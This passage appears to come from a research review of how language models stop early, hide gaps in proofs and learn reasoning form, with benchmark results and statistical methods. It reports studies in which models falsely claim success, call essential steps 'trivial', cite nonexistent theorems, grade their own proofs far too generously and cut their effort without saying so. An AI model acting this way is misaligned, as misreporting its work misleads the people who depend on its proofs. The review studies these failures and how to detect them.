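| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 12 | 281 | 269 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 0 | 211 | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 17 | 201 | 184 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 0 | 181 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 198 | 39 | 180 | 141 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 199 | 41 | 179 | 138 |
| Kimi K3 | 84 | 3 | 165 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 114 | 6 | 152 | 146 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 134 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Of the 835 forced continuations, 118 (14%) ended in a proof. About a fifth of the early stops by DeepSeek and Gemini were premature in this sense. Without the rule, these two models would have dropped from fifth and sixth place to the bottom of the table. A lack of budget can't explain those stops, since the models went on to succeed with money they already had. No comparison group started afresh with the remaining money, so it's unclear whether continuing from the old work was better than a new attempt.

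The number of forced continuations is a poor measure of how readily a model quits, because the threshold was $20 for every model and $20 buys far more work from a cheap model than from an expensive one. On the tasks that all nine models solved, DeepSeek typically cost about a fifth as much as the median model.

The rule is also of little use for Opus 5, which gave up on 128 tasks but only three times before the threshold. Arnal and colleagues also ran Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own software for coding agents, with the same limit of $200. It solved 218 tasks in Claude Code and 211 in the standard setup. It solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code. In 18 of these, both runs had taken the same mathematical approach, but the standard run stopped with only one or two parts of the proof missing. The median cost of the 20 tasks was $56 in Claude Code and $120 in the standard setup, so money wasn't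 the obstacle. Opus 5 solved 13 other tasks only in the standard setup, so some of the difference may be luck. Still, when a model stops seems to depend partly on the software around it.

Whether a model was right to stop depends on whether the standard is its own ability or that of other models. Opus 4.8 gave up on all 191 tasks it failed. Other models solved 132 of these, so by their standard most of its stops look premature. But when the researchers made it continue after 134 of its early stops, it never found a proof. Those stops were reasonable for a model of its ability, at least with this budget and software. Astra failed 60 tasks, 59 of which no other model solved.

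Hidden gaps are rare in this benchmark because Lean flags incomplete proofs to the model. Of the 2,969 final reports, only 10 were wrong, all of them false claims of success. Of the 1,369 failed runs, 1,327 ended because the model gave up. These models can report failure when a checker repeatedly flags it. A model writing a proof in ordinary prose gets no such signal, so its reports could be much less accurate.

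### Eleven attempts at one problem

A single failure can't show that a model is unable to solve a problem. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* examines eleven independent attempts by one unnamed model at the same problem. One attempt reached the correct answer, a large integer. Naskręcki had written the problem for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

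If the model's true success rate is 1 in 11, ten attempts would all fail about 39% of the time. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one success would take 32 attempts. The true rate is also very uncertain, since one success in eleven is compatible with rates from about 0.2% to 41%.

In *AutoformBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each attempted 72 tasks three times, and each model had the same outcome in all three runs on 69 of them. Those runs included the rule against early stopping, so they don't show how consistent the models would be without it.

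None of the ten failed attempts at Naskręcki's problem ended with a plain admission of failure. Five submitted code that gave a wrong answer. Two answered zero because they confused one part of the answer vanishing with there being no cases to count. The other three guessed from small cases, and their answers were all between 6.4% and 6.8% too high. These three shared the same bias, so someone who saw only their answers might have taken the close agreement as a sign that they were roughly right.

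Every attempt included an expression of doubt, even the successful one, which gave its answer as "our best guess". If a judge had broken the labelling rule given earlier and treated doubt as giving up, it would have labelled the correct answer as giving up.

Naskręcki also observed that the reasoning became more compressed and less rigorous as the token budget ran down. Running out of tokens can therefore produce compressed claims instead of an admission of failure, and a researcher might mistake those claims for a stylistic habit. Rerunning the problem with a larger budget would help distinguish the two causes. The study's final answers are more reliable evidence than its scores for partial progress, some of which don't match its table of the steps found in each attempt.

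### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about models that stop early concerns puzzles rather than proofs. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on four kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

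Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. The amount of reasoning rose as the puzzles got harder but, more surprisingly, began to fall near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though the models were mostly well below their length limits (64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models). This drop in reasoning was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models face a fundamental limit.

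In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. The strongest objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left together. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the researchers had counted every attempt at those sizes as a failure. A model that stopped and answered that the puzzle was impossible would have been right. Lawsen argued that the models did this, but gave no count of how often.

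For the Tower of Hanoi, the reply quoted a model that had stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they almost always succeeded, in a small number of trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could have carried it out, because writing a well-known program is a different task from working through thousands of moves.

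An actual shortage of space doesn't explain the collapse. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room to solve the puzzle with 12 disks, and most models failed with fewer than nine. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models were misjudging how much room they had. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that the limit cut off no outputs when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models attempted the puzzle.

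Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Given only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. For the Tower of Hanoi, they requested only a few moves at a time, which comes close to telling a model to continue. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks, and beyond that point it used fewer tokens per request. So answer length was at most part of the problem.

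When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together, they struggled with four or more disks but kept using many tokens, often moving the same disks back and forth. Because the same model reduced its effort in one setup but not the other, falling effort looks less like a fixed property of the model.

A small, constant error rate could explain the collapse in accuracy. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes the shortest n-disk solution with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1). At 99% per move, this is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and almost zero for ten. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) contains the same formula but treats an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching. A constant error rate would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help. It wouldn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet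 went wrong within 50 moves with 12 disks but got past 100 moves with 10, or why the models reasoned less.

Later models could carry out much longer procedures. On a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps in a single response, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, by giving each move to a separate model call and using votes to catch errors. No single call could abandon the whole task, so the result shows what models can do when software decides when to stop.

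Falling effort isn't universal in later models either. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the models tested used several times as many tokens on the hardest puzzles as on the easiest, although GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, found something similar on mostly unsolved mathematical problems. GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of 39,900 tokens on failed runs and 18,400 on correct ones, and the other six models compared this way also used more on failed runs. The researchers also discuss models giving up early, so the behaviour may not have disappeared.

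The dispute shows that a model can cut its effort without saying so. A giving-up score would miss this if the judge read only the final answer. Token counts would reveal the reduced effort, but not whether the cause was a habit, a misjudged limit or a sensible decision.

### Steps that models wrongly called trivial

Experts skip steps too, and a research paper that justified everything would be very hard to read. A skipped step therefore shows little unless we also know whether it is true and whether somebody can fill it in.

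In early 2025, models often skipped steps that failed this test. For *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), four people with olympiad experience graded eleven models' proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model attempted every problem four times. The prompt stated that skipping important steps would lower the grade, but o3-mini still frequently called essential steps "trivial". Gemini 2.5 Pro made skipped steps look justified by citing theorems that the graders couldn't find, including in all four of its attempts at the last problem.

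Models also checked a few small cases and then asserted the general statement. This is risky even when the pattern looks convincing. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it equals 41².

The graders noted only two admissions of failure in 264 attempts, both by o3 on the same problem. Almost every gap was therefore hidden, which is the extreme form of the trade in the example at the start of this section. Training on automated grades could have made this behaviour worse by rewarding false proofs far more than admissions of failure. Human graders gave o3-mini's proofs an average total of 0.9 points out of 42, but o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5.

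Scores have risen a great deal since then. The best total in *Proof or Bluff?* was 12.6 out of 42, from a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, whose earlier version had scored 2.0. The newer version came out after the problems were public, so it may have been trained on them. By 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol had reached the 93.4% on ProofRank mentioned earlier. The scores aren't directly comparable because the problems and grading differ, but grading alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Models that solve more problems have fewer occasions to admit failure or hide a gap, so both counts can fall even if the models behave just as before on the problems they can't solve.

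### Asking for the missing argument

The simplest way to test a skipped step is to ask the model that wrote the proof to fill it in. The request should include the claim and what the proof had established by that point, but not the rest of the proof, or the model might assume the conclusion. For the earlier claim that a product of three consecutive integers is "clearly" divisible by 6, a good answer would give separate arguments for divisibility by 2 and by 3. This would show that the model can justify the step now, but not that it had worked out the argument when it wrote "clearly". The model's raw reasoning might show that, if the researchers can see it.

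Asking a fresh model to fill the gap tests whether another reader could. A much stronger model might supply a difficult argument that the original model could not have found. The step would then be true, but skipping it would have hidden most of the work. Researchers should therefore use a solver of similar ability and record the length of the missing argument, since omitting two lines is ordinary shorthand but omitting two pages leaves out something substantial.

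Either model might also produce a convincing argument for a false claim. Researchers can measure how often this happens by mixing in steps they know to be true and steps they have made false. Suppose mathematicians accept the model's argument for 90% of the true steps and 20% of the false ones. If they accept it for 76 of 100 steps from real proofs, the correction used earlier for a judge's errors gives the share of true steps as (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 80%, so the other 20 steps would be hidden errors.

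*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a benchmark that needs no human graders. Its proofs use a very simple formal language, so a computer can check each answer. Two kinds of task, proof masking and gap-filling, test whether a model can reconstruct missing inferences and work with the structure of a proof. The proofs are short enough to fit easily within a model's limits, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou deliberately avoided puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, where a model might fail because the answer is long.

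Tests of 24 models showed rapid progress on the basic tasks, but models were still far from solving the hardest ones, which include versions of masking and gap-filling. When filling gaps in proofs about equations, many models were much more confident than their accuracy justified. Finding out whether a model can fill in a step therefore requires making it do so, not just asking whether it could.

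Models also often wrote proofs containing faulty inferences that they rejected when shown the same inferences alone. This is encouraging for step expansion, because a model can sometimes recognise its own errors and hidden gaps if researchers show it one step at a time. However, ProofGrid's problems are abstract logic with no mathematical subject matter, so the results may not carry over to proofs in ordinary prose.

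Formalising the skipped step in Lean is the most reliable way to check whether it is true, provided that the Lean statement matches the claim. A failure to formalise it is much weaker evidence, because the obstacle may be missing theory. In Astra's successful *AutoformBench* solutions, 94% of the code the proofs relied on was in supporting definitions and lemmas. Success also depends heavily on access to tools. On 230 of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could test and revise its code, but only 6 when it had to answer in one go.

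The missing idea may come from the translator rather than the written proof, as with the lemmas in a Lean version. Arnal and colleagues ran Opus 5 on all 341 tasks with and without the textbook's proof. It solved 204 with the proof and 200 without it, so a model this capable can often supply an argument itself.

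## Testing whether form alone produces ability

If a model's lemmas and backtracking are only imitation, teaching another model to write them without the underlying mathematics shouldn't help it solve problems. Several groups tested this in 2025 by training models on solutions that looked right but had corrupted content. These solutions usually helped, sometimes nearly as much as correct ones. But the experiments used raw reasoning for puzzles and problems with checkable answers, not written proofs, so they bear on lemma scores only by analogy.

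### Wrong solutions with good habits

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why one small model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B, improved more with training than another, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes whatever it wrote in successful attempts more likely. The two models started at a similar level, but by the end Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

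Gandhi and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini label four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Subgoal setting is the closest of these to lemma decomposition. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before reinforcement learning. To see whether the habits mattered, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed them, trained Llama on these, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did at least as well as Qwen, and it did equally well when every example solution was wrong.

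Longer text alone didn't have this effect. When the reasoning in the examples was left out or replaced with placeholder tokens of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%. But Llama didn't learn only from the wrong examples, because the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded correct answers. The examples gave Llama a way of working, and the rewards trained it to reach correct answers that way.

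The habits also changed during the reinforcement learning, in ways that would mislead a judge. When the examples displayed all four habits, backtracking and checking became more common, but subgoal setting and working backwards became rarer, so a score for decomposition would have fallen while the model improved. Late in its own training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another until one worked. It was still checking, but a judge looking for statements of verification would have found fewer.

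### What researchers mean by form

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) took 4,618 correct solutions with long reasoning by QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, and damaged them in many ways. The researchers then trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the originals and on each damaged version. For the version with wrong answers, they used a similar number of QwQ's failed solutions.

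| Training solutions | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
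| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

In the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", Li and colleagues use "structure" to mean whether each step follows sensibly from the earlier ones. Shuffling the steps removed most of the gain, even though it kept the length, the vocabulary and the individual arguments. Removing the keywords, the most visible sign of reflection, lowered the score by only about three points. So logical order was the part of the form that mattered most, and a judge can't assess it without following the mathematics.

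Content mattered as well. A solution with a wrong answer may be correct until its last few lines, and one with 70% of its digits replaced still has its words and algebra. Training on solutions with every digit replaced left the model far worse than it had been before training. The small differences in the table deserve some caution because one of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. Three problems account for most of the gap between training on correct solutions and training on solutions with wrong answers.

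One of the milder versions, with 67% of the steps deleted, probably gives the clearest example in this literature of a model adopting the style of reasoning without becoming more accurate. The model trained on it used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its average accuracy was 53.5%, slightly below the original's.

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to write down the form. They studied 17,000 successful pieces of reasoning by a leading reasoning model and found four recurring stages: framing the problem, exploring, verifying and combining the results. Phrases such as "Wait" and "What if", which they call pivots, mark the moves between stages. They described the stages and pivots in a prompt for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and used its solutions to train three smaller models. For comparison, they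 trained the same models on genuine reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Training material | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o's imitation, altered to end in a wrong answer | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o's imitation, correct | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
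| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

The imitation worked nearly as well as the real thing for the two smaller models. But the title overstates what the experiment shows. Lippmann and Yang write that they "do not claim that style alone improves reasoning", because the altered solutions still contain correct reasoning up to the answer. The table also has no row for ordinary GPT-4o solutions without the stages and pivots, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the style and how much from training on about 18,000 worked solutions.

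GPT-4o's own results are better evidence for an effect of form. With the style prompt, its score on MATH500 rose from 75.4% to 81.2%, although nobody had taught it any new mathematics. The gain isn't purely a matter of style, since the prompt told GPT-4o to test its intermediate results and consider alternatives, and a model that follows these instructions will do some actual checking.

### Reasoning about the wrong maze

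Ordinary mathematical text is hard to spoil completely, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes. They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path and a log of how a standard algorithm, A*, had searched for it. At each stage, A* explores the square with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The log records these numbers for every square, so a program can check whether a log written by the model describes a valid search of the maze. The researchers then made a second training set in which each maze kept its correct path but had the log from a different maze.

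A model trained only on mazes and paths solved 10.0% of mazes like those in its training set. A model trained with correct logs solved 79.9%, and one trained with swapped logs solved 83.3%. On another type of maze, the model trained with correct logs solved 56.2% and the one trained with swapped logs solved 89.1%. The models trained with swapped logs never wrote a valid log.

Even the models trained on correct logs sometimes solved a maze while producing an invalid log. On the second type of maze, the model solved 56.2% of the mazes, and 81.1% of the solved ones had a valid log. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths, it solved 89.1%, but only 43.4% of the solved ones had a valid log. Anyone judging the model's reasoning by its logs would have concluded that it was getting worse.

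This seems to contradict the finding by Li and colleagues that their model got worse when its training solutions contained steps from other problems. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the logs, accuracy fell, but it recovered as they swapped more. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. This may explain the difference between the two results, because each swapped log was still a coherent search of some maze, while the inserted steps made each solution incoherent.

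It's still odd that a log of the wrong maze helps at all. One possible explanation is that models use the tokens they write to store partial results, in a way that needn't match what the tokens mean to a reader, as *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) provides some evidence that tokens store results. Keeping only the numbers and symbols in models' worked steps made little difference, and the models did even better on five-digit multiplication when special tokens replaced some of the written results. Training a maze model on meaningless filler of the same length would help show whether it needs the form of a search log or just more room to compute.

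Valmeekam and colleagues found largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, which already had general training. But a maze log differs from a written proof because readers can check a path without the log, while they can't check a proof if its lemmas are about a different theorem.

### Whether the ability was already there

A less surprising explanation for much of this is that training may only make a model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve some of the time, which researchers call elicitation. For example, a model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, since 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81. Training it to work more like it does in its successful attempts could raise its score a lot without teaching it any mathematics.

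The results of Li and colleagues fit this well. On a benchmark of olympiad problems, their trained models did about as well in one attempt as the original models did in 2 to 16, where a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. Training barely improved models with little ability to elicit, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which had solved less than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues also report notable gains from fewer than 920 training examples, and a model seems unlikely to learn much new mathematics from so few.

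This evidence isn't conclusive, because two models can have the same total score while solving different problems. A stricter test would check whether the problems the trained model solves are the ones the original model sometimes solved.

Elicitation can't explain the maze results, because those models started with no ability to elicit. But they were trained on half a million correct paths, and all four experiments left the model with some source of correct information.

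| Study | What the researchers spoiled | Where correct information still came from |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | The example solutions | Rewards for correct answers in later training |
| Li and colleagues | Answers, digits or the order of steps | The model's earlier training and whatever remained intact |
| Lippmann and Yang | The final answers | The model's earlier training and the reasoning before the answer |
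| Valmeekam and colleagues | The link between log and maze | The correct path for every maze |

So none of them shows that form alone produces ability. They suggest that form can help a model use correct information from elsewhere.

Llama copied backtracking from Claude's examples and then improved far more than it had without them. Even if it could already do the arithmetic, the copied habit helped. This is a problem for the imitation explanation, because a model's lemmas could also be both copied and useful.

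### When copied form does harm

Copied form can also make a model worse. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short, tidy solutions from a public collection, and its score on MATH500 fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, a study of how to choose training examples for small models, found that solutions polished by a stronger model often got higher quality scores than the small model's own solutions but made worse training material. This was apparently because their style was harder for the small model to learn. A judge of form may therefore prefer text that is less useful for teaching a model to solve problems.

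*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggests that training on another model's outputs can harm a model because each model reasons best in its own style, including its usual phrases, decompositions and checks. If so, a lemma structure that helps one model could hinder another.

Some newer work also suggests that student models copy the more obvious features of a teacher's reasoning without its function. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compared the length of models' reasoning with how hard people found the same problems. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning tended to write more on problems that people found harder, with a correlation of 0.64. Across 14 models, students trained on such reasoning copied its length, but the length of their own reasoning matched human difficulty much less closely.

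But cutting text that looks superfluous can also remove text that is useful for training. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) trained student models on compressed reasoning. These models kept up to 96% of the accuracy they would have had with the full text, but models of every size did better with it.

Prompts can cause superficial copying too. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave reasoning models worked examples before a new problem. When an example shared a lot of vocabulary with the new problem, the models sometimes copied the example's intermediate steps, or even its conclusion.

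### Testing a single step

Training experiments measure the average effect of a kind of form. To test whether a single step matters, researchers can alter it and check if the answer changes.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this by resampling. They stopped a model just before a sentence, let it continue 100 times, and recorded the final answers. They did the same from just after the sentence, and compared the two sets of answers. If the model had written nearly the same sentence again in a continuation from before it, they left that continuation out, since it says little about what happens without the sentence. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers,

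D = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

where p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gets the right one 50% of the time without the sentence and 80% with it. Then D = 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22, using natural logarithms. If the sentence makes no difference, D is zero.

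By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt mattered more than sentences that recall a fact or carry out a calculation. One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. Its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after that sentence would not have shown this rise, because it hadn't done the conversion yet.

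This gives some support to the view that structure matters, since choosing lemmas is more like planning than calculating. However, the main experiment covered only 20 pieces of reasoning by one 14-billion-parameter model, all on problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered steps instead of resampling them. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step, asked the model for its answer at that point, and measured how much its confidence in its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, which tests whether the step is necessary, and once with the earlier steps also altered, which tests whether the step is sufficient to steer the model to that answer. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

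TTS = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a model writes "12 × 15 = 180" and then checks the result with "120 + 60 = 180". Altering the check might lower the model's confidence in 180 only from 98% to 96%, because the first line is still there. But if the first line is wrong, the model's confidence in 180 might be 70% with the correct check and 10% with an altered one. The score averages the two drops, ½(0.02 + 0.60) = 0.31, so the check counts as a real contribution even though it made little difference when the first line was correct.

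A revised version of the paper covers models from 2026. On competition problems from the MATH benchmark, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Some were self-checks, which a judge would probably count as signs of careful reasoning. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its reasoning steps and had it answer again, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy. The researchers also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 pruned examples. Its reasoning on MATH shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

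### Why a step with no measured effect may still matter

"Decorative" is too strong for some of these steps. Suppose a model is proving that 6 divides n³ − n, and writes that one of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3. Resampling might replace that sentence with a remark about even numbers. But the model still has to prove divisibility by 3, so in most continuations it will state the same fact a few lines later. The measured effect of the sentence would be close to zero, even though every successful continuation contains that fact. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully handle cases like this.

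Altering the step has other limitations as a test. Because Zhao and colleagues ask for an answer straight away, they may miss a step that becomes useful only later, such as the decision to convert 66666 to decimal. Changing numbers also works poorly on a step like "try factoring first", which contains none. And on an easy problem, the model may be able to answer without any written reasoning, so no step will appear to matter, even though the same kind of step could matter a lot on a harder problem.

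Researchers could separate redundant steps from ornamental ones by changing several steps at once, such as every occurrence of a repeated lemma. They could also remove a lemma and count how often the model reintroduces the idea. A lemma that the model keeps reintroducing is probably needed, whereas one that never returns, and whose absence doesn't affect the result, is probably ornamental. The pruning experiment took a step in this direction by removing many steps together. But it tested whether the model could finish from the steps that remained, and the model may have needed the deleted steps to write the remaining ones.

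All these methods measure the effect on a final answer, which creates another difficulty for proofs. A proof's conclusion is usually known in advance, so researchers would have to grade the argument in every continuation. With 100 continuations for each sentence, they would have to rely on an LLM judge or a proof checker.

### Changing the surface and keeping the mathematics

Researchers can change how a problem is presented while keeping the mathematics the same. A model that relies on familiar wording should then do worse.

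Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this for 1,051 problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, set between 1938 and 2024. They made four versions of each problem with new variable names: a sensible description, a string of unrelated words such as "walnutVioletTerrace", a misleading mathematical term, or random characters. A fifth version, the kernel variant, has different constants but should need the same main steps. They call the result PutnamGAP and tested 18 models on it, including these three:

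| Model | Original | Descriptive names | Misleading names | Random characters | New constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 75.2% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 49.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 23.0% | 21.7% | 21.4% | 13.8% |

Random names modestly lowered the accuracy of every model, though not always by a statistically significant amount. The models could still solve most of the problems they had been able to solve with the original names, so their success can't have depended entirely on recognising the notation.

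Changing the constants lowered performance more, but the result is harder to interpret. Old Putnam problems have published solutions, so models may have remembered some of them. The new constants may also have made some problems harder, and o3 both generated and checked the variants, so some may contain errors. Hao and colleagues reduced the risk of errors with repeated automatic checks and a human review of 10% of the variants.

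They also tried renaming on 514 simpler algebra problems, where random names lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 89.3%. The model solved 35 problems only in the original version and 13 only in the renamed one. If renaming made no difference, these 48 problems should have split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. This comparison, McNemar's test, uses only the problems whose outcome changed, so differences in difficulty between problems don't obscure the effect.

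*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) reports a similar test in Lean, so it needed no judge. The 68 problems come from the Natural Number Game, a tutorial that builds up arithmetic from basic axioms. Li replaced names such as "add" with increasingly random strings and gave each model five attempts per theorem at each level of scrambling. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved significantly fewer problems with scrambled names. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant drop, though GPT-5's p-value was 0.09, so a small drop remains possible.

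All five models took longer. Li attributes this to a more intensive search when familiar names are missing, but some of the extra time may come from random strings taking up more tokens. The scrambling also leaves the structure of arithmetic intact, so a model could in principle recognise it. None of the models mentioned doing so, but this is weak evidence that they didn't, because a model's written reasoning can match its computation only loosely.

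These surface tests cover models that newer ones have surpassed, so they don't show how sensitive the best models of late 2026 are to renaming. AI has solved open problems since then, so it's unlikely that those models only recall published solutions, but a model that finds new proofs can still make mistakes when the notation is unfamiliar.

Researchers could also rename the variables in a problem and see whether the model then splits its proof into different lemmas. If it did, its choice of lemmas would depend partly on wording. This test could use the problems on which researchers already compare models.

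## Comparing model generations on the same problems

A newer model's proofs could contain more lemmas than an older model's just because people gave it harder problems. To rule this out, researchers can have both models attempt the same problems under the same conditions, and then compare the two proofs of each problem. Statisticians call this a matched-pair design. A careful version has five steps:

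1. Fix the problems, prompt, tools and budget, and write down the main comparison, before anyone sees a proof.
2. Run each model several times on every problem, alternating between the models over the same few days.
3. Remove model names and tell-tale formatting, and shuffle the proofs.
4. Label every proof with the same version of the same judge, after validating it on a sample from each model.
5. Compare the labels within each problem, then average over the problems.

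Test dates matter because companies can change how a model runs without changing its name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one fixed model version used its thinking mode in 59% of runs in June. When the researchers tried to restore that behaviour in August, the model used the mode in every run. If researchers test one generation in June and the other in August, they can't separate such a change from a difference between the models.

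The judge's version matters at least as much. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Jizhou Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers on the accept side of the scale, while Opus 5.5 rated only 10% that way. Between the two, 95 papers moved from accept to reject, and none moved the other way. If researchers labelled an older model's proofs with Opus 4.6 and a newer model's with Opus 5.5, they might find a large decline that came entirely from the judge. They should therefore relabel the old proofs with the newer judge instead of reusing the old scores.

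### A worked example

Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt 200 problems once, and an accurate judge records whether each proof contains a lemma.

| | Newer model uses lemmas | Newer model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Older model uses lemmas | 90 | 18 |
| Older model doesn't | 42 | 50 |

The newer model uses lemmas on 132 problems (66%) and the older one on 108 (54%), a difference of 12 percentage points. Let b be the number of problems on which only the newer model uses lemmas, c the number on which only the older one does, and n the total. The standard error of the difference is

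SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(60 − 2.88) / 200 ≈ 0.038

so the 95% confidence interval is 12 ± 7.4 points, or about 5 to 19. McNemar's statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (42 − 18)² / 60 = 9.6

which gives p ≈ 0.002.

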